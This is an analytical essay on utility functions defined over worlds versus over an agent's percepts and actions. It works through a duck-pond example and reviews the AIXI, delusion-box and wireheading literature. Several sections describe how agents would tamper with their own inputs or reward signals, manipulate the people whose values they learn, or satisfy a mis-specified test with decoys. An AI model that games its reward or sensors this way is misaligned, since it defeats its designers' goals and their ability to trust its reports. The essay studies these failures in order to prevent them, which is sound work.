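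$$P^\pi(w, h) = \pi(a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid h_1) \cdots \pi(a_m \mid h_{m-1}) \times P(w, e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

The last factor is the probability, under the prior, that the world develops as in $w$ and returns the percepts $e_1 \dots e_m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, whatever its reasons for taking them. Dividing $P^\pi(w, h)$ by its sum over all worlds gives $P(w \mid h)$, and the other factors cancel because they depend only on $h$. Two people with the same prior and the same interaction history should therefore have the same beliefs about the ducks, even if one followed a plan and the other tossed a coin at every step.

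The rest is the law of total expectation, which says that averaging within groups and then across the groups gives the overall average. Here each group consists of the worlds compatible with one interaction history:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[u] = \sum_h P^\pi(h) \sum_w P(w \mid h)\, V(w) = \sum_{w,h} P^\pi(w,h)\, V(w) = \mathbb{E}^\pi[V]$$

The same policies are therefore best by $u$ and by $V$. The order of the policies and the sizes of the differences between them are also the same under both functions. The argument still holds partway through an agent's life if every probability is conditional on its history so far, so the same next actions are best by both functions.

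Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, states the result for an agent that earns a reward at each step without perceiving it. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, usually without seeing the outcome. Kosoy replaces each unseen reward with its expected value given the history so far. This doesn't change any policy's expected total reward, even when later rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step.

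The proof relies on five conditions:

- One fixed prior. The agent must predict the results of its actions with the same prior that went into $u$.
- Actions in the history. If $h$ left them out, the factors for the policy would not cancel.
- A complete history. It must contain every percept that the policy can respond to.
- One agent with a fixed boundary. Each world history must contain exactly one interaction history that belongs to the agent, which is no longer so if someone copies the agent or it dies partway.
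- A finite average. $V$ must have a finite expected value given each history, as it always does if $V$ is bounded.

### A camera on the pond

Suppose the warden puts up a camera that will send the woman a single image at the end of the year. She has one decision to make now. She can send money for a fence, which gives the ducks a 0.8 chance of survival. She can do nothing, which gives them a 0.1 chance. Or she can pay a technician to make the camera show old footage of ducks, which gives them a 0.3 chance because the technician's visits frighten off a few foxes. Unless she fakes the image, it has a 0.9 chance of being right, whether or not the ducks survive. Her $V$ is 1 if the ducks live and 0 if they die.

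If she sends money and sees ducks, the probability that they are alive is

$$u(\text{send, ducks}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.72}{0.74} \approx 0.973$$

The same calculation gives the other values.

| Action | Image | Probability of the image | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money | ducks | 0.74 | 0.973 |
| Send money | no ducks | 0.26 | 0.308 |
| Do nothing | ducks | 0.18 | 0.500 |
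| Do nothing | no ducks | 0.82 | 0.012 |
| Fake the camera | ducks | 1 | 0.300 |

Sending money has an expected $u$ of $0.74 \times 0.973 + 0.26 \times 0.308 = 0.80$. Doing nothing scores 0.10 and faking the camera 0.30. These values equal the ducks' chances of survival, as the theorem requires. She can never fake the camera and see an empty pond, so $u$ can have any value for that history. The function ranks sending money and seeing an empty pond slightly above faking the camera and seeing ducks.

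A function of the image alone cannot do this. Let $x$ be the value of seeing ducks and $y$ the value of seeing none. The three actions then score:

$$\text{send: } 0.74x + 0.26y \qquad \text{nothing: } 0.18x + 0.82y \qquad \text{fake: } x$$

If $x$ is greater than $y$, faking is the best action, because it guarantees $x$. If $y$ is greater than $x$, doing nothing beats sending by $0.56(y - x)$. If they are equal, all three actions tie. No choice of $x$ and $y$ makes sending money the single best action.

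A function over sensory input can therefore represent her concern only if it also takes her actions as input. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, defined utility over sequences of percepts for the sake of a proof, and called this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves.

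The actions matter because the same image is different evidence after different actions. An image of ducks means a 0.973 chance that they are alive if the woman always sends money, but a 0.3 chance if she always fakes the camera, so no single value for the image holds for both policies. Hibbard (2011) similarly argues in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an artificial agent whose utility function left out actions could not take into account that some of its actions stop it from observing its environment.

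Leaving out a percept causes the same problem. Suppose the woman sends money, sees the image, and then decides whether to buy winter feed. If $u$ ignored the image, the history "sent money, bought feed" would need a value of 0.973 under a policy of buying feed when she sees ducks, and 0.308 under a policy of buying it when she sees none.

### Beliefs inside the values

The original $V$ contains only the information that living ducks are worth 1 and dead ducks 0. The number 0.973 also depends on how well fences work and how reliable the camera is. Suppose the camera is right only 50 per cent of the time. Its image is then worthless as evidence, so $u(\text{send, ducks})$ and $u(\text{send, no ducks})$ should both be 0.80. An agent that keeps the old $u$, but uses the new beliefs to predict the image, gives sending money a score of

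$$0.5 \times 0.973 + 0.5 \times 0.308 = 0.64$$

The money helps the ducks as much as before, but the agent undervalues it because it now expects more images of an empty pond and still counts each one as bad news.

Sending money remains the best action in that case, but an outdated $u$ can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the camera works as it did at first and the warden is a thief, so the ducks have only a 0.1 chance if she sends money. Faking the camera gives them a 0.3 chance, so it is now her best action for them. An agent that believes this but keeps the old $u$ scores sending at $0.18 \times 0.973 + 0.82 \times 0.308 \approx 0.43$ and faking at 0.30, so it sends the money.

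This problem arises when someone changes the prior itself, for example when a designer corrects an agent's model of the world but leaves its table of utilities alone. If the designer had written down $V$ instead, they would not need to change it, because $V$ is the same function under every prior. Ordinary learning does not cause the problem. If a neighbour writes to tell the woman about the warden, the letter is a percept, and a complete $u$ already has values for histories that contain such a letter.

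The average should also cover every world the evidence leaves open. Hibbard's translation has the same form as the one above, but he averages only over the hidden states of the single model that best explains the history. Suppose a fence is certain to save the ducks under the best model, which has a probability of 0.6, and certain to fail under the only other model, which has a probability of 0.4. Moving the ducks to a sanctuary would save them with a probability of 0.8 under either model. An agent that uses only the best model scores the fence at 1 and the sanctuary at 0.8, so it builds the fence, although the fence's chance of success across the two models is only 0.6. The error shrinks as the best model's probability approaches 1. Hibbard's models can include chance events, and he argues that a single such model is adequate for a universe like ours.

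A translated function is usually more complicated as well. With ten images instead of one, a table of $u$ has 1,024 entries for each action, while $V$ still needs only two numbers. Kosoy warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation after the translation, unless it exploits the new function's special form.

She also identifies a quantity that the translation does not preserve. Bayesian regret is the difference between the expected utility an agent gets and what it would get if it knew the true environment from the start. In her example, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, gives each possibility a probability of one half, and always receives the same uninformative observation. The starting state is worth 1/2. If each reward counts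 for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an agent that knew the right action would get

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9.5$$

The ignorant agent can expect only 5 under any policy, so its regret is 4.5. After the translation, every history is worth 1/2 per step, even to an agent that knows the truth, so that agent also scores 5 and the regret is zero.

The agent's choices are the same either way, since all its policies tie. But a woman in this position would have reason to regret her ignorance only if she cared about ducks, rather than just about her history. A function over worlds can therefore assign a different value to knowing something than its translation does, even when nothing the agent can do would reveal it.

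### One function of histories, many functions of worlds

Knowing $u$ is not enough to work out $V$. After the woman has sent money and seen ducks, the probability that they are alive is exactly 36/37. Here are three ways of valuing the two worlds that she might then be in:

| What the agent values | Ducks alive | Ducks dead | Average, given the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ducks' survival | 1 | 0 | 0.973 |
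| Having sent money and seen ducks | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| The ducks' death, if she has sent money and seen ducks | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.973 |

If the three functions agree about every other history, they have the same $u$, so agents with these values and the same prior will rank all policies alike. In this history, the third agent perversely prefers that the ducks be secretly dead, but none of its actions can determine whether they are.

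The second row also gives the converse of the translation. Since a world history includes the agent's actions and percepts, any function of interaction histories is also a function of world histories:

$$V^*(w) = u(h(w))$$

Here $h(w)$ is the interaction history that $w$ contains. This equation needs no prior and holds in every world, whereas the translation from worlds to histories holds only on average and only for a given prior. The perception-determined functions are therefore a subset of the world-determined ones. The commenter argued the reverse, that the world-determined functions an agent can calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones. Each world-determined function does correspond to a function over histories, but many correspond to the same one.

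An observer who watches the woman send money cannot tell whether she cares about the ducks or about having a certain kind of history. New evidence will not help, because it becomes part of the history and affects both valuations in the same way. The two motives would lead to different actions under a different prior. Had she believed from the start that the warden was a thief, she would have faked the camera if she cared about the ducks, but sent money if she valued histories according to the old $u$. An observer cannot run this test, because the same person cannot begin life again with other beliefs.

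Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Kosoy notes that, for any policy and any prior, it is easy to construct a history-dependent reward that makes the policy optimal. One such reward is 1 if every action so far is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Even a man who throws a letter into a pond every Tuesday maximises a function of this kind. The fact that someone's behaviour maximises such a function is therefore no evidence that they value histories. Kosoy thinks rewards that depend only on the state of the environment are arguably a better model of goal-directed behaviour, because being optimal for such a reward seems to be a stronger condition.

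### AIXI with values over worlds

AIXI maximises rewards that arrive in its percepts, but its formula already contains a sum over possible worlds. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, it takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

This is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible history up to the last action, AIXI averages over the possible last percepts and picks the last action with the highest average. It then does the same for the action before that, knowing how it will act afterwards, and so on back to the present. With one step left, this is the calculation the woman did for the camera.

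The weight $\xi$ comes from the prior. AIXI treats each possible world as a program $q$ that takes in actions and returns percepts, and it gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The weight of a history is the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

(Strictly, AIXI divides this by the weight of the history so far. The divisor is the same for every action it could take next, so it does not affect the choice.)

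Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function $U(h)$ over the whole sequence of actions and percepts:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} U(a_1 e_1 \dots a_m e_m)\; \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

The sum of rewards is one possible $U$, so her version includes the original. Heinisch considers specifying such a function strictly harder than handing out rewards, because the designer has to know the function in advance. She also considers it strictly safer for the same reason.

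Alex Mennen replied in December 2012 that this function still depends only on what the agent can see and do. It could penalise actions that look like tampering with the agent's input, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties. He pointed out that the program the world runs on and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so he defined utility over pairs of a program and an action sequence. To fit this into AIXI, he wrote out $\xi$ as a sum over programs and moved the utility inside it:

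$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} U(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This agent values the world directly. $U(q, a_{1:m})$ can be 0 in a world where the pond is empty and the agent sees old footage of ducks, even though its percepts are the same as in a world full of ducks.

The translation turns Mennen's agent into one of Heinisch's. Given a history, the probability of each program that fits it is the program's weight divided by the total weight of all the programs that fit. The expected utility is therefore

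$$u(h) = \frac{1}{\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})} \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} U(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

If we put this $u$ into Heinisch's formula, it is multiplied by $\xi$ and the two factors of $\xi$ cancel, leaving Mennen's formula. The two agents therefore choose the same action after every history. Since functions over histories can produce the behaviour Mennen wants, his complaint has more force when it is about what a designer can write down. It is more natural to work out what is happening in a world and then judge it than to list the right value for every possible record of actions and percepts. The designer must still find a way to identify ducks in a program and, as Heinisch objected, to recognise the programs in which the agent is deceiving itself.

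Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework of utility over interaction histories covers the earlier proposals for AIXI, including Mennen's. It covers Mennen's proposal only if its values over the world are first translated into values over histories, and only if the resulting function meets their continuity requirement.

The value of $u(h)$ can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose only two programs fit the woman's history. In the first, which takes 10 bits to write, the ducks are alive. In the second, which takes 12 bits, they are dead and the camera shows old footage. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so $u(h) = 4/5$. In another programming language the lengths might be swapped, giving $u(h) = 1/5$. If both programs keep producing the same images forever, no further image will change either number.

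Even where evidence is available, an agent may never collect it. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI does not explore enough and keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely. For any policy that a computer could follow, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards do not fall too close to zero. Suppose the woman's prior makes her almost certain that the ducks will die if she ever stops writing to the warden. She keeps writing, so she never finds out whether this is true. The translation preserves expected value under the agent's own prior, so it does not correct a bad prior. Adding a separate drive to explore can reduce the problem.

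Finally, the averages have to exist. If there are finitely many possible percepts and the agent looks a finite number of steps ahead, only finitely many histories are possible, so Heinisch's expected utility is finite even if $U$ is unbounded. For each history, however, Mennen's formula sums over infinitely many programs, and that sum can diverge. For example, suppose $V$ is the number of ducks, with no upper bound. A few extra bits can turn a program for a pond with a thousand ducks into one for a pond with more ducks than there are atoms in the universe, which increases the number of ducks far more than it reduces the program's weight.

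De Blanc proved a theorem of this kind for utility functions over percepts. If the function is computable and has no upper limit, then under a prior like AIXI's the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. He shows that there is an infinite sequence of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so infinitely many of them each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility sum. The theorem doesn't apply directly to functions over worlds, though de Blanc thought it might extend to some of them. The simplest remedy he suggests is a bounded utility function. If $V$ always lies between 0 and 1, so does $u$, because $u$ is an average of values of $V$.

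An agent that never stops acting has an infinite complete history. AIXI looks only a limited number of steps ahead, which leaves out part of what $V$ may depend on. Mennen instead compared policies over the whole infinite future. The translation still works there if it sums over the programs that reproduce the entire infinite sequence of percepts. To guarantee that a best policy exists, he assumed a form of continuity, as Wyeth and Hutter do. Without that assumption, a best policy may not exist, but the agent can choose a tiny acceptable shortfall at the first step, pick any policy within that shortfall of the upper limit on expected value, and follow it for ever.

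## Agents that can control what they perceive

The translated function can score a faked image correctly because the interaction history records that the woman paid for the fake. Some agents have far more control over their senses than she does. Wireheading is named after the wire in a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, who connected it to the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pushing a bar.

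An artificial agent that receives rewards can do much the same if one of its actions raises the reward directly. Agents that have a utility function but no reward signal contain nothing that corresponds exactly to the wire. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) considers the delusion box a natural way to extend the idea to these agents, because it lets an agent change any of its percepts, not only a reward.

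### A program on the cable

The delusion box comes from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The paper begins with a robot whose designers want it to explore. If they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it will soon discover that driving in circles is the best policy. Ring and Orseau expect intelligent agents to find similar shortcuts by manipulating their own inputs, since an agent in the real world has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings. The delusion box represents any mechanism that lets an agent do this.

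Suppose that a machine now looks after the ducks. Every morning a counter in the reeds sends it the number of ducks along a cable, and every evening it can shut a gate against the foxes. It can also load a small program onto the cable. In Ring and Orseau's terms, the pond and the counter are the inner environment, and the cable is the delusion box. Each action $a_t$ has two parts, a program $d_t$ for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. If the counter sends $o^e_t$, the machine receives

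$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes every count through unchanged. The machine could load a program that adds 20 to each count, or one that always returns 50.

Ring and Orseau assume the inner environment cannot read the program. The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider a delusion box as probable as their arguments require. This is a substantial assumption for agents modelled on AIXI, which may stop exploring too early.

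### Four agents and what they do with the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all choose actions by the same formula:

$$a = \arg\max_a v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's prior, and $|h|$ is the number of steps in the history $h$. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to. The value of a history is its utility $u(h)$ times a weight $w$ that depends on how far ahead it lies, plus the value of the best action from there. The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$.

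| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | all future steps, each with half the weight of the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly; otherwise 0 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
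| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all the worlds that fit the history | only the step $m$ steps ahead |

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it loads a program that sets the reward to 1 and leaves everything else alone. At the pond, it would read "10 ducks, reward 1". Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Ring and Orseau bound the value per step of each choice:

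$$v(\text{use the box}) > P \qquad v(\text{don't}) < P\,\bar r + (1 - P)$$

The bounds favour honest work because, under them, if there is no box, an agent that tried to use one gets no reward and an agent that didn't gets a perfect reward. Even so, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$. If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

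The goal-seeking agent has no reward to alter, but its goal is a condition on its observations. Suppose the goal is to observe a count of 50 ducks, and the agent would need ten steps to increase the flock to that number. A program in the box can produce the same count in one step. Since each step of delay halves the value, increasing the flock is worth less than $2^{-10}$, while using the box is worth more than $P \times 2^{-1}$, where $P$ is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent therefore uses the box if $P$ is greater than 1 in 512. The argument holds only if the box is faster. If the agent could reach 50 ducks in a single step, the same bound would require $P$ to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

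The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. It always guesses the most probable observation, so each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining worlds, weighted by probability. If worlds with delusion boxes have a total prior probability of 1/8, about three errors are enough to convince the agent that it is in one of them. If the exact world it is in has a prior probability of $2^{-100}$, the agent could make about a hundred errors before it learns to predict that world. It can avoid most of those errors by loading a program into the box that returns 50 every morning.

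For the knowledge-seeking agent, such a program would be useless. Its utility rises as its observations rule out possible worlds. Suppose eight worlds remain, each with a delusion box and a prior probability of 1/64. If the machine makes the cable return 50, all eight worlds predict 50, so none of them drops out and the agent's utility stays at $-1/8$. If it reads the real counts, and each count rules out half of the remaining worlds, three mornings leave one world and a utility of $-1/64$. (Ring and Orseau require utilities to lie between 0 and 1, but adding 1 to these would not change the agent's choices.)

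Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving that information.

### How much of this is proved

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. The inequalities for the reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents are close to proofs if the agent comes to believe in the box strongly enough. The argument about prediction combines a known limit on the number of errors with an informal claim about how quickly the agent comes to believe in the box.

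The case for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper's statement covers only an optimal agent that already knows the true environment, and so knows which observations would rule out the most worlds for a learner. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove it. They also claim only that the optimal agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". For instance, the agent would lose no information if the box added 20 to every count, because it could subtract the 20.

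They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to serve as an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. But it places no value on ducks, so it would let the foxes in if opening the gate would teach it more than shutting it.

The other three agents fail because their utility functions reward observations regardless of how the agent obtained them. Those functions depend only on interaction histories, but that does not explain the failure, since the knowledge-seeking agent avoids it with a utility function, $-\rho(h)$, that also depends only on the history. The translation of a concern for ducks fits the general formula too, and it can account for how observations were obtained because the history includes the program $d_t$.

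### Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

In her post on AIXI, Heinisch compares the agent's rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI tries to make the bars as high as possible and cannot connect them to any pattern in the environment. In a paper from the same year as Ring and Orseau's, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent without rewards. His observation-utility maximiser has a fixed utility function $U$ over interaction histories and picks the action with the highest expected $U$. Heinisch later used the same formula.

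Dewey argues that an observation-utility maximiser has no motive to seize a reward signal. A reward maximiser predicts what its rewarder will send and acts to increase it, so it may deceive or replace the rewarder. An observation-utility maximiser computes $U$ itself and, like JGWeissman's agent that uses its present evaluation, would judge a plan to rewrite $U$ by its current $U$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is an overview of the problems that arise when an agent is part of its own environment. According to this overview, an advanced reward-driven agent works against each attempt to prevent wireheading, but "the problem vanishes" with observation-utility agents.

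A critic of Dewey's draft denied that there was any real difference between maximising utility and maximising reward. He argued that the machine must contain hardware that calculates expected utility and hardware that picks the action with the highest result, so the second part is maximising a reward that it gets from the first. Dewey replied that the agent tries to bring about worlds that score highly by its current utility function, not worlds to which it will later assign a high utility. This reply succeeds as a description of how the agent chooses. The critic's objection is more serious if the agent's other actions can accidentally damage the hardware that calculates utility, or if its designers have built it to compare that hardware's future outputs.

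A commenter wondered whether de Blanc had changed his mind, because Dewey defines utility over interaction histories, which seems to make it determined by perception. Another reader doubted that such a function could describe human values well, and recalled Dewey once talking about a hidden reward tape, which was apparently left out of the paper.

Interaction histories include actions, so $U$ can be the translation of a concern for ducks, but Dewey's definition doesn't require this. If $U$ is the sum of the rewards in the history, the agent is AIXI again. If $U$ is 1 when the counter reads 50, the agent is close to Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which has no reward signal and still deceives itself. Dewey's change removes the motive to tamper with a signal that carries the agent's score, but an agent whose fixed $U$ depends on the counter's readings still has a motive to tamper with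 the counter.

### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard's model-based utility functions, from 2012, deal with the counter. The agent calculates utility in two steps:

1. It infers a model of the environment from its interaction history.
2. It calculates utility from the internal states of that model.

In symbols, with $z$ for a sequence of the model's internal states, $q^*$ for the model that best explains the history so far, and $U$ for a function over those states:

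$$q^* = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\, U(z)$$

The earlier worry about relying on a single best model applies here too. The utility function $U$ takes as input the states that the model uses to explain the observations, rather than the observations themselves, and this is what matters for the delusion box.

Hibbard gave examples of agents with such functions that choose not to delude themselves. The duck machine shows how an agent can come to make this choice. Suppose the gate has been open every night and foxes take ten ducks a night. On Wednesday the machine tries a program that repeats Tuesday's count, and on Thursday it removes it.

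| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 70 | 60 | 60 (program) | 40 |
| Ducks | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The machine sees only the top row. A model in which each honest reading is ten below the previous reading wrongly predicts 50 for Thursday. A model with a hidden number that falls by ten a night, whatever the cable shows, correctly predicts 40. So the history gives the machine a reason to distinguish the ducks from the readings.

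On Thursday evening it has time either to shut the gate or to load a program that shows 60. Its model predicts the following for Friday:

| Action | Hidden number | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the gate | 40 | 40 |
| Load the program | 30 | 60 |

The machine loads the program if its utility is the reading, and shuts the gate if its utility is the hidden number. The model makes the same predictions in both cases, so the machine doesn't need more intelligence or information to shut the gate.

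Hibbard also uses himself as an example. He writes that he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine because he values his health and his wife, and his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing them. This illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence about people in general, many of whom know what addiction does and become addicted anyway.

He admits that the method needs an accurate model, but points out that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is only partly reassuring, because that mistake produces a very surprising observation, and some mistakes don't. If the machine had never removed its program from the cable, the readings would have stayed at 60, and a model that equates the reading with the number of ducks would have fitted them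 perfectly. With that model, the machine would believe that it had stopped the losses by loading the program, and no later reading would correct it. Models are judged by how well they predict observations, so an error about the ducks that never affects a reading doesn't make a model less likely to be chosen.

This may be why Hibbard's result requires, among other things, prior knowledge of the environment. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* summarises the result as requiring that the agent have some foreknowledge of its environment, which may involve chance, and a utility function defined in terms of its internal model instead of a reward function. A machine that knew from the start that counters and ducks are different things would not have to learn this by experimenting with the cable.

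### When the agent has to learn what to value

Dewey and Hibbard both assume that somebody can supply the function. Designers who can't write it down may want the agent to learn it, and learning brings back some of the temptation to tamper. Dewey's value learner has many candidate utility functions and weights them by their probability given the interaction history:

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

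*Value learners and wireheading* discusses a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone must judge an action by the utility function it will have afterward, when it may know more about what its owner wants. This looks much like the rule that leads to wireheading, since a drone that judges by its future function might try to acquire one that is easy to satisfy. But the update here is an abstract calculation rather than a physical event. The designer specifies in advance, through $P(U \mid h)$, which actions and observations count as evidence about $U$. If the drone damages its own memory so that it later calculates with a different function, the damage does not count as learning, and the drone gets no credit for it when it plans.

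The drone can still tamper with the evidence. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that is trying to find out what people want and give it to them might hand out the drug, because people who take it become much easier to satisfy. The agent would have true beliefs about what those people now want, and it would not be faking any observation.

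Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "corrupting the reward generator". His remedy is a utility function that uses the values of humans at one time to evaluate outcomes at another. If today's people judge tomorrow's world, the agent gains nothing by changing what tomorrow's people want. However, that judgement would ignore any good reasons people might have by tomorrow for changing their minds.

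In Everitt and Hutter's (2016) value reinforcement learning, the agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. They remove the incentive to wirehead by using a constraint on the agent's beliefs to restrict its actions. This has a practical advantage over a function that penalises each kind of tampering separately, because the designers do not have to list the actions that count as wireheading. However, the constraint depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, so an agent that is wrong about how its reward sensor works could still choose an action that corrupts the sensor.

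### Must the function mention the box?

Mennen thought he had avoided the problem by defining utility over programs and actions. He wrote that with this formulation "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". Heinisch replied in a comment that it solves wireheading only if the designer can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. Otherwise the function won't evaluate those environments correctly, and the same problem remains, "just phrased differently".

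Mennen answered that this seemed fairly straightforward for AIXI. Some programs imitate another program's communication with the agent while doing something else in the background, but AIXI considers both programs.

Heinisch and Mennen seem to be answering different questions. He explains how the agent assigns probabilities to worlds with and without a delusion box, and his explanation is correct as far as it goes. She asks how the function should score such a world once the agent has considered it. Here are three worlds in which the machine reads 60, with the scores that two different functions would give them:

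| World | Ducks | Score by ducks | Score by reading, minus 1,000 if the machine loads a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the cable | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The machine loads a program | 30 | 30 | −940 |
| A prankster loads a program | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A function that counts ducks scores all three cases correctly without mentioning the cable, so Heinisch asks for more than Mennen needs. The designer doesn't have to list every possible delusion box, because a box doesn't change the number of ducks. The designer would need that list to patch a rule about readings. The patch in the last column misses the prankster, so a machine with that function would have an incentive to leave the counter's hut unlocked.

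But the function still has to identify the ducks in the agent's model, which may be a long string of instructions with no part labelled "ducks". Suppose the designer tells it to look for the quantity that matched the counter on all the days when the cable transmitted accurately. Both the number of ducks and the signal at the machine's end of the cable matched the counter on those days. If the rule picks out the signal, Mennen's agent will load the program as readily as AIXI would. The problem gets worse when the agent replaces its model with one that divides up the world differently. Heinisch is therefore right that utility over worlds does not prevent wireheading by itself, though Mennen's claim holds for a function that already counts the right thing.

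Tyler, a commenter on Heinisch's post, raised a related objection, asking how a machine with only sensory data could tell real utility from apparent utility. De Blanc's reply covers a machine that is still deciding whether to load a program, since it can predict both 30 ducks and a reading of 60. If a prankster has already tampered with the cable, the machine may never find out, and it has to average over the possibilities. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that a prankster has made 30 ducks read as 60, a reading of 60 means 57 ducks on average. The machine may then be badly wrong, as the woman was before she heard about the foxes.

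Tyler also warned that it is hard to get the function right when a superintelligent agent is working to widen the gap between the designer's best efforts and the best possible ones. Mennen's reply does not refute this warning. A designer who means ducks but writes a test that wooden decoys can pass will get decoys, and the more capable the agent is, the more surely it will find the easiest thing that passes. Yet even that agent is changing the world rather than deceiving itself, and it may know that the decoys are made of wood. Its behaviour shows that the designer failed to specify a concern for ducks, not that no function could express one.

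The signal in the cable is another example. It is a physical thing outside the machine, so a utility function that refers to it by mistake is still a function over worlds. The mistake does not show that the machine could only have valued its inputs. It happened because the designer had several things in the world to choose from and described the wrong one.

### Formal results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work states more exactly when tampering pays. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) contains a short theorem about agents whose reward is a function of their observations, with a value between 0 and 1. It makes three assumptions:

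- A tampering action gives an expected observed reward of 1 in every state.
- No ordinary action, meaning one that affects observations only by changing the state of the world, gives an expected observed reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- The tampering action is always available.

If each reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, an agent that always tampers gets $1/(1 - \gamma)$ in total. An agent that takes an ordinary action first gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1 - \gamma)$, however well it continues. The difference is at least

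$$1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

so tampering is always better. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, the totals are 10 and at most 9.8.

Ring and Orseau's argument about rewards has the same structure, except that their agent is unsure whether the delusion box exists. The newer theorem is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions easy to check. In the pond example, a program that makes the cable return 50 satisfies the first assumption if the reward depends on the reading, but not if the score depends on the number of ducks, because loading the program saves no ducks. In the second case, the theorem gives no reason to expect tampering, whatever the machine can do to its cable.

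An agent with modest wants may still tamper with its reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents whose rewards were bounded and levelled off as the agents became satisfied. In DoorKey, a small puzzle in which the agent must use a key to get through a door, only 2 of 80 runs succeeded when the agents could also tamper with the reward, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't. In a repeat with a penalty of 0.01 for each use of the tampering action, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 20 of 20 without the action. On a second puzzle, none of 20 runs succeeded, although the researchers had expected 6 to. A bound on utility keeps an agent's averages finite, as de Blanc's theorem requires, but it doesn't change what the utility depends on. The experiments did not include an agent that valued the open door itself, so they don't test Hibbard's proposal.

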